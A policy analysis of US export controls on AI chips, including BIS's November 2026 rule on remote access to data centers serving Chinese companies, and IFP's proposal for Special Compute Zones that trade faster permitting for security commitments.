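BIS finally removed most of the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, including its control on model weights. The same regulation created a new license requirement for data centers abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains the gap this requirement was meant to close. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, so a Chinese company could go to a third country to rent chips it wasn't allowed to buy.

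Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which need roughly 1 MW.

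The rule also addresses two problems a facility license would face. It adds together "linked data centers" that share resources and balance work as a single system, so a Chinese company that rented 400 H100s at each of two linked sites would exceed the threshold. It also covers later changes of use, so an operator can't import chips for local customers and then rent them to Chinese ones. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

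BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it suspected that buyers there were passing them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns that this exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage over other operators in Thailand. Kapoor and Narayanan feared that licensing AI developers would have a similar effect.

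| Data center | Does the exporter need a U.S. license for the chips? |
|---|---|
| In the UAE, owned by Amazon, xAI or an approved Emirati company | No, since July 2026 |
| In Thailand or the other four countries, owned by an American company | No, but the exporter must report |
| In the same five countries, owned by a local company | Yes |
| In any foreign country, with more than about 760 H100s serving Chinese companies | Yes |

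An American developer trying to avoid a facility license at home could therefore build in several foreign countries without an export license. The federal government currently requires no facility license for a 1 GW AI campus in Ohio. If Congress created one, it could apply the same conditions to foreign sites that American companies own or rent, and make chip exports depend on meeting them. The Senate's moratorium bill takes a cruder approach and would ban exports to countries without comparable laws.

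Other governments might resist. Bernabei and colleagues quote a French commission's complaint that President Biden's 2023 order reinforced American dominance by slowing AI development abroad. American control over chips would also weaken if other countries learned to make enough good ones, though Huawei is still far behind Nvidia.

### Faster permits in return for security

IFP, by contrast, proposes "Special Compute Zones", where the federal government would help companies quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 GW if they protected their models from foreign spies. That minimum is about four times the IT power of Colossus 2, so no existing campus would be large enough.

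The offer is attractive because power is hard to get. A new transmission line takes ten years on average. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a rebuilding.tech paper by IFP's Tim Fist, reports that developers withdraw more than 70% of the energy projects waiting for a grid connection. In a zone, the government would offer federal land or old coal plant sites, shorten environmental reviews, lend money for new power plants, and move orders for turbines and transformers to the front of the queue.

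In return, companies would have to invest in security. IFP thinks they spend too little because each fears falling behind if it slows down to protect its models. Government hackers would test the sites, and officials would vet people in sensitive jobs and help protect shipments of equipment. Fist also wants new security specifications to cover the networks between data centers.

This approach would give companies a reason to build at home, which partly addresses the worry that they would move abroad. It would also give the government leverage, because delays are expensive and a company that gets power a year sooner can afford a lot of security.

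But the bargain is voluntary. A company that found its own gas turbines, or preferred a smaller site, could refuse it and have no security duties. The government would also have less leverage once the power plant was running, unless the loan or lease let it keep inspecting.

Fist suggests exempting projects from endangered species rules and shielding them from legal challenges, which would put some of the burden on people living nearby. They might have trouble even going to court, while neighbors of a proposed reactor can ask to take part in a public hearing. The government could speed up its own reviews and still let neighbors sue, though some projects would then take longer.

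IFP's conditions are about theft and sabotage, so a developer in a zone could train whatever it liked. Congress could also require developers to report large training runs, or to stop one when ordered. Each added requirement would make the offer less attractive, but companies facing a wait of several years for power might still accept.
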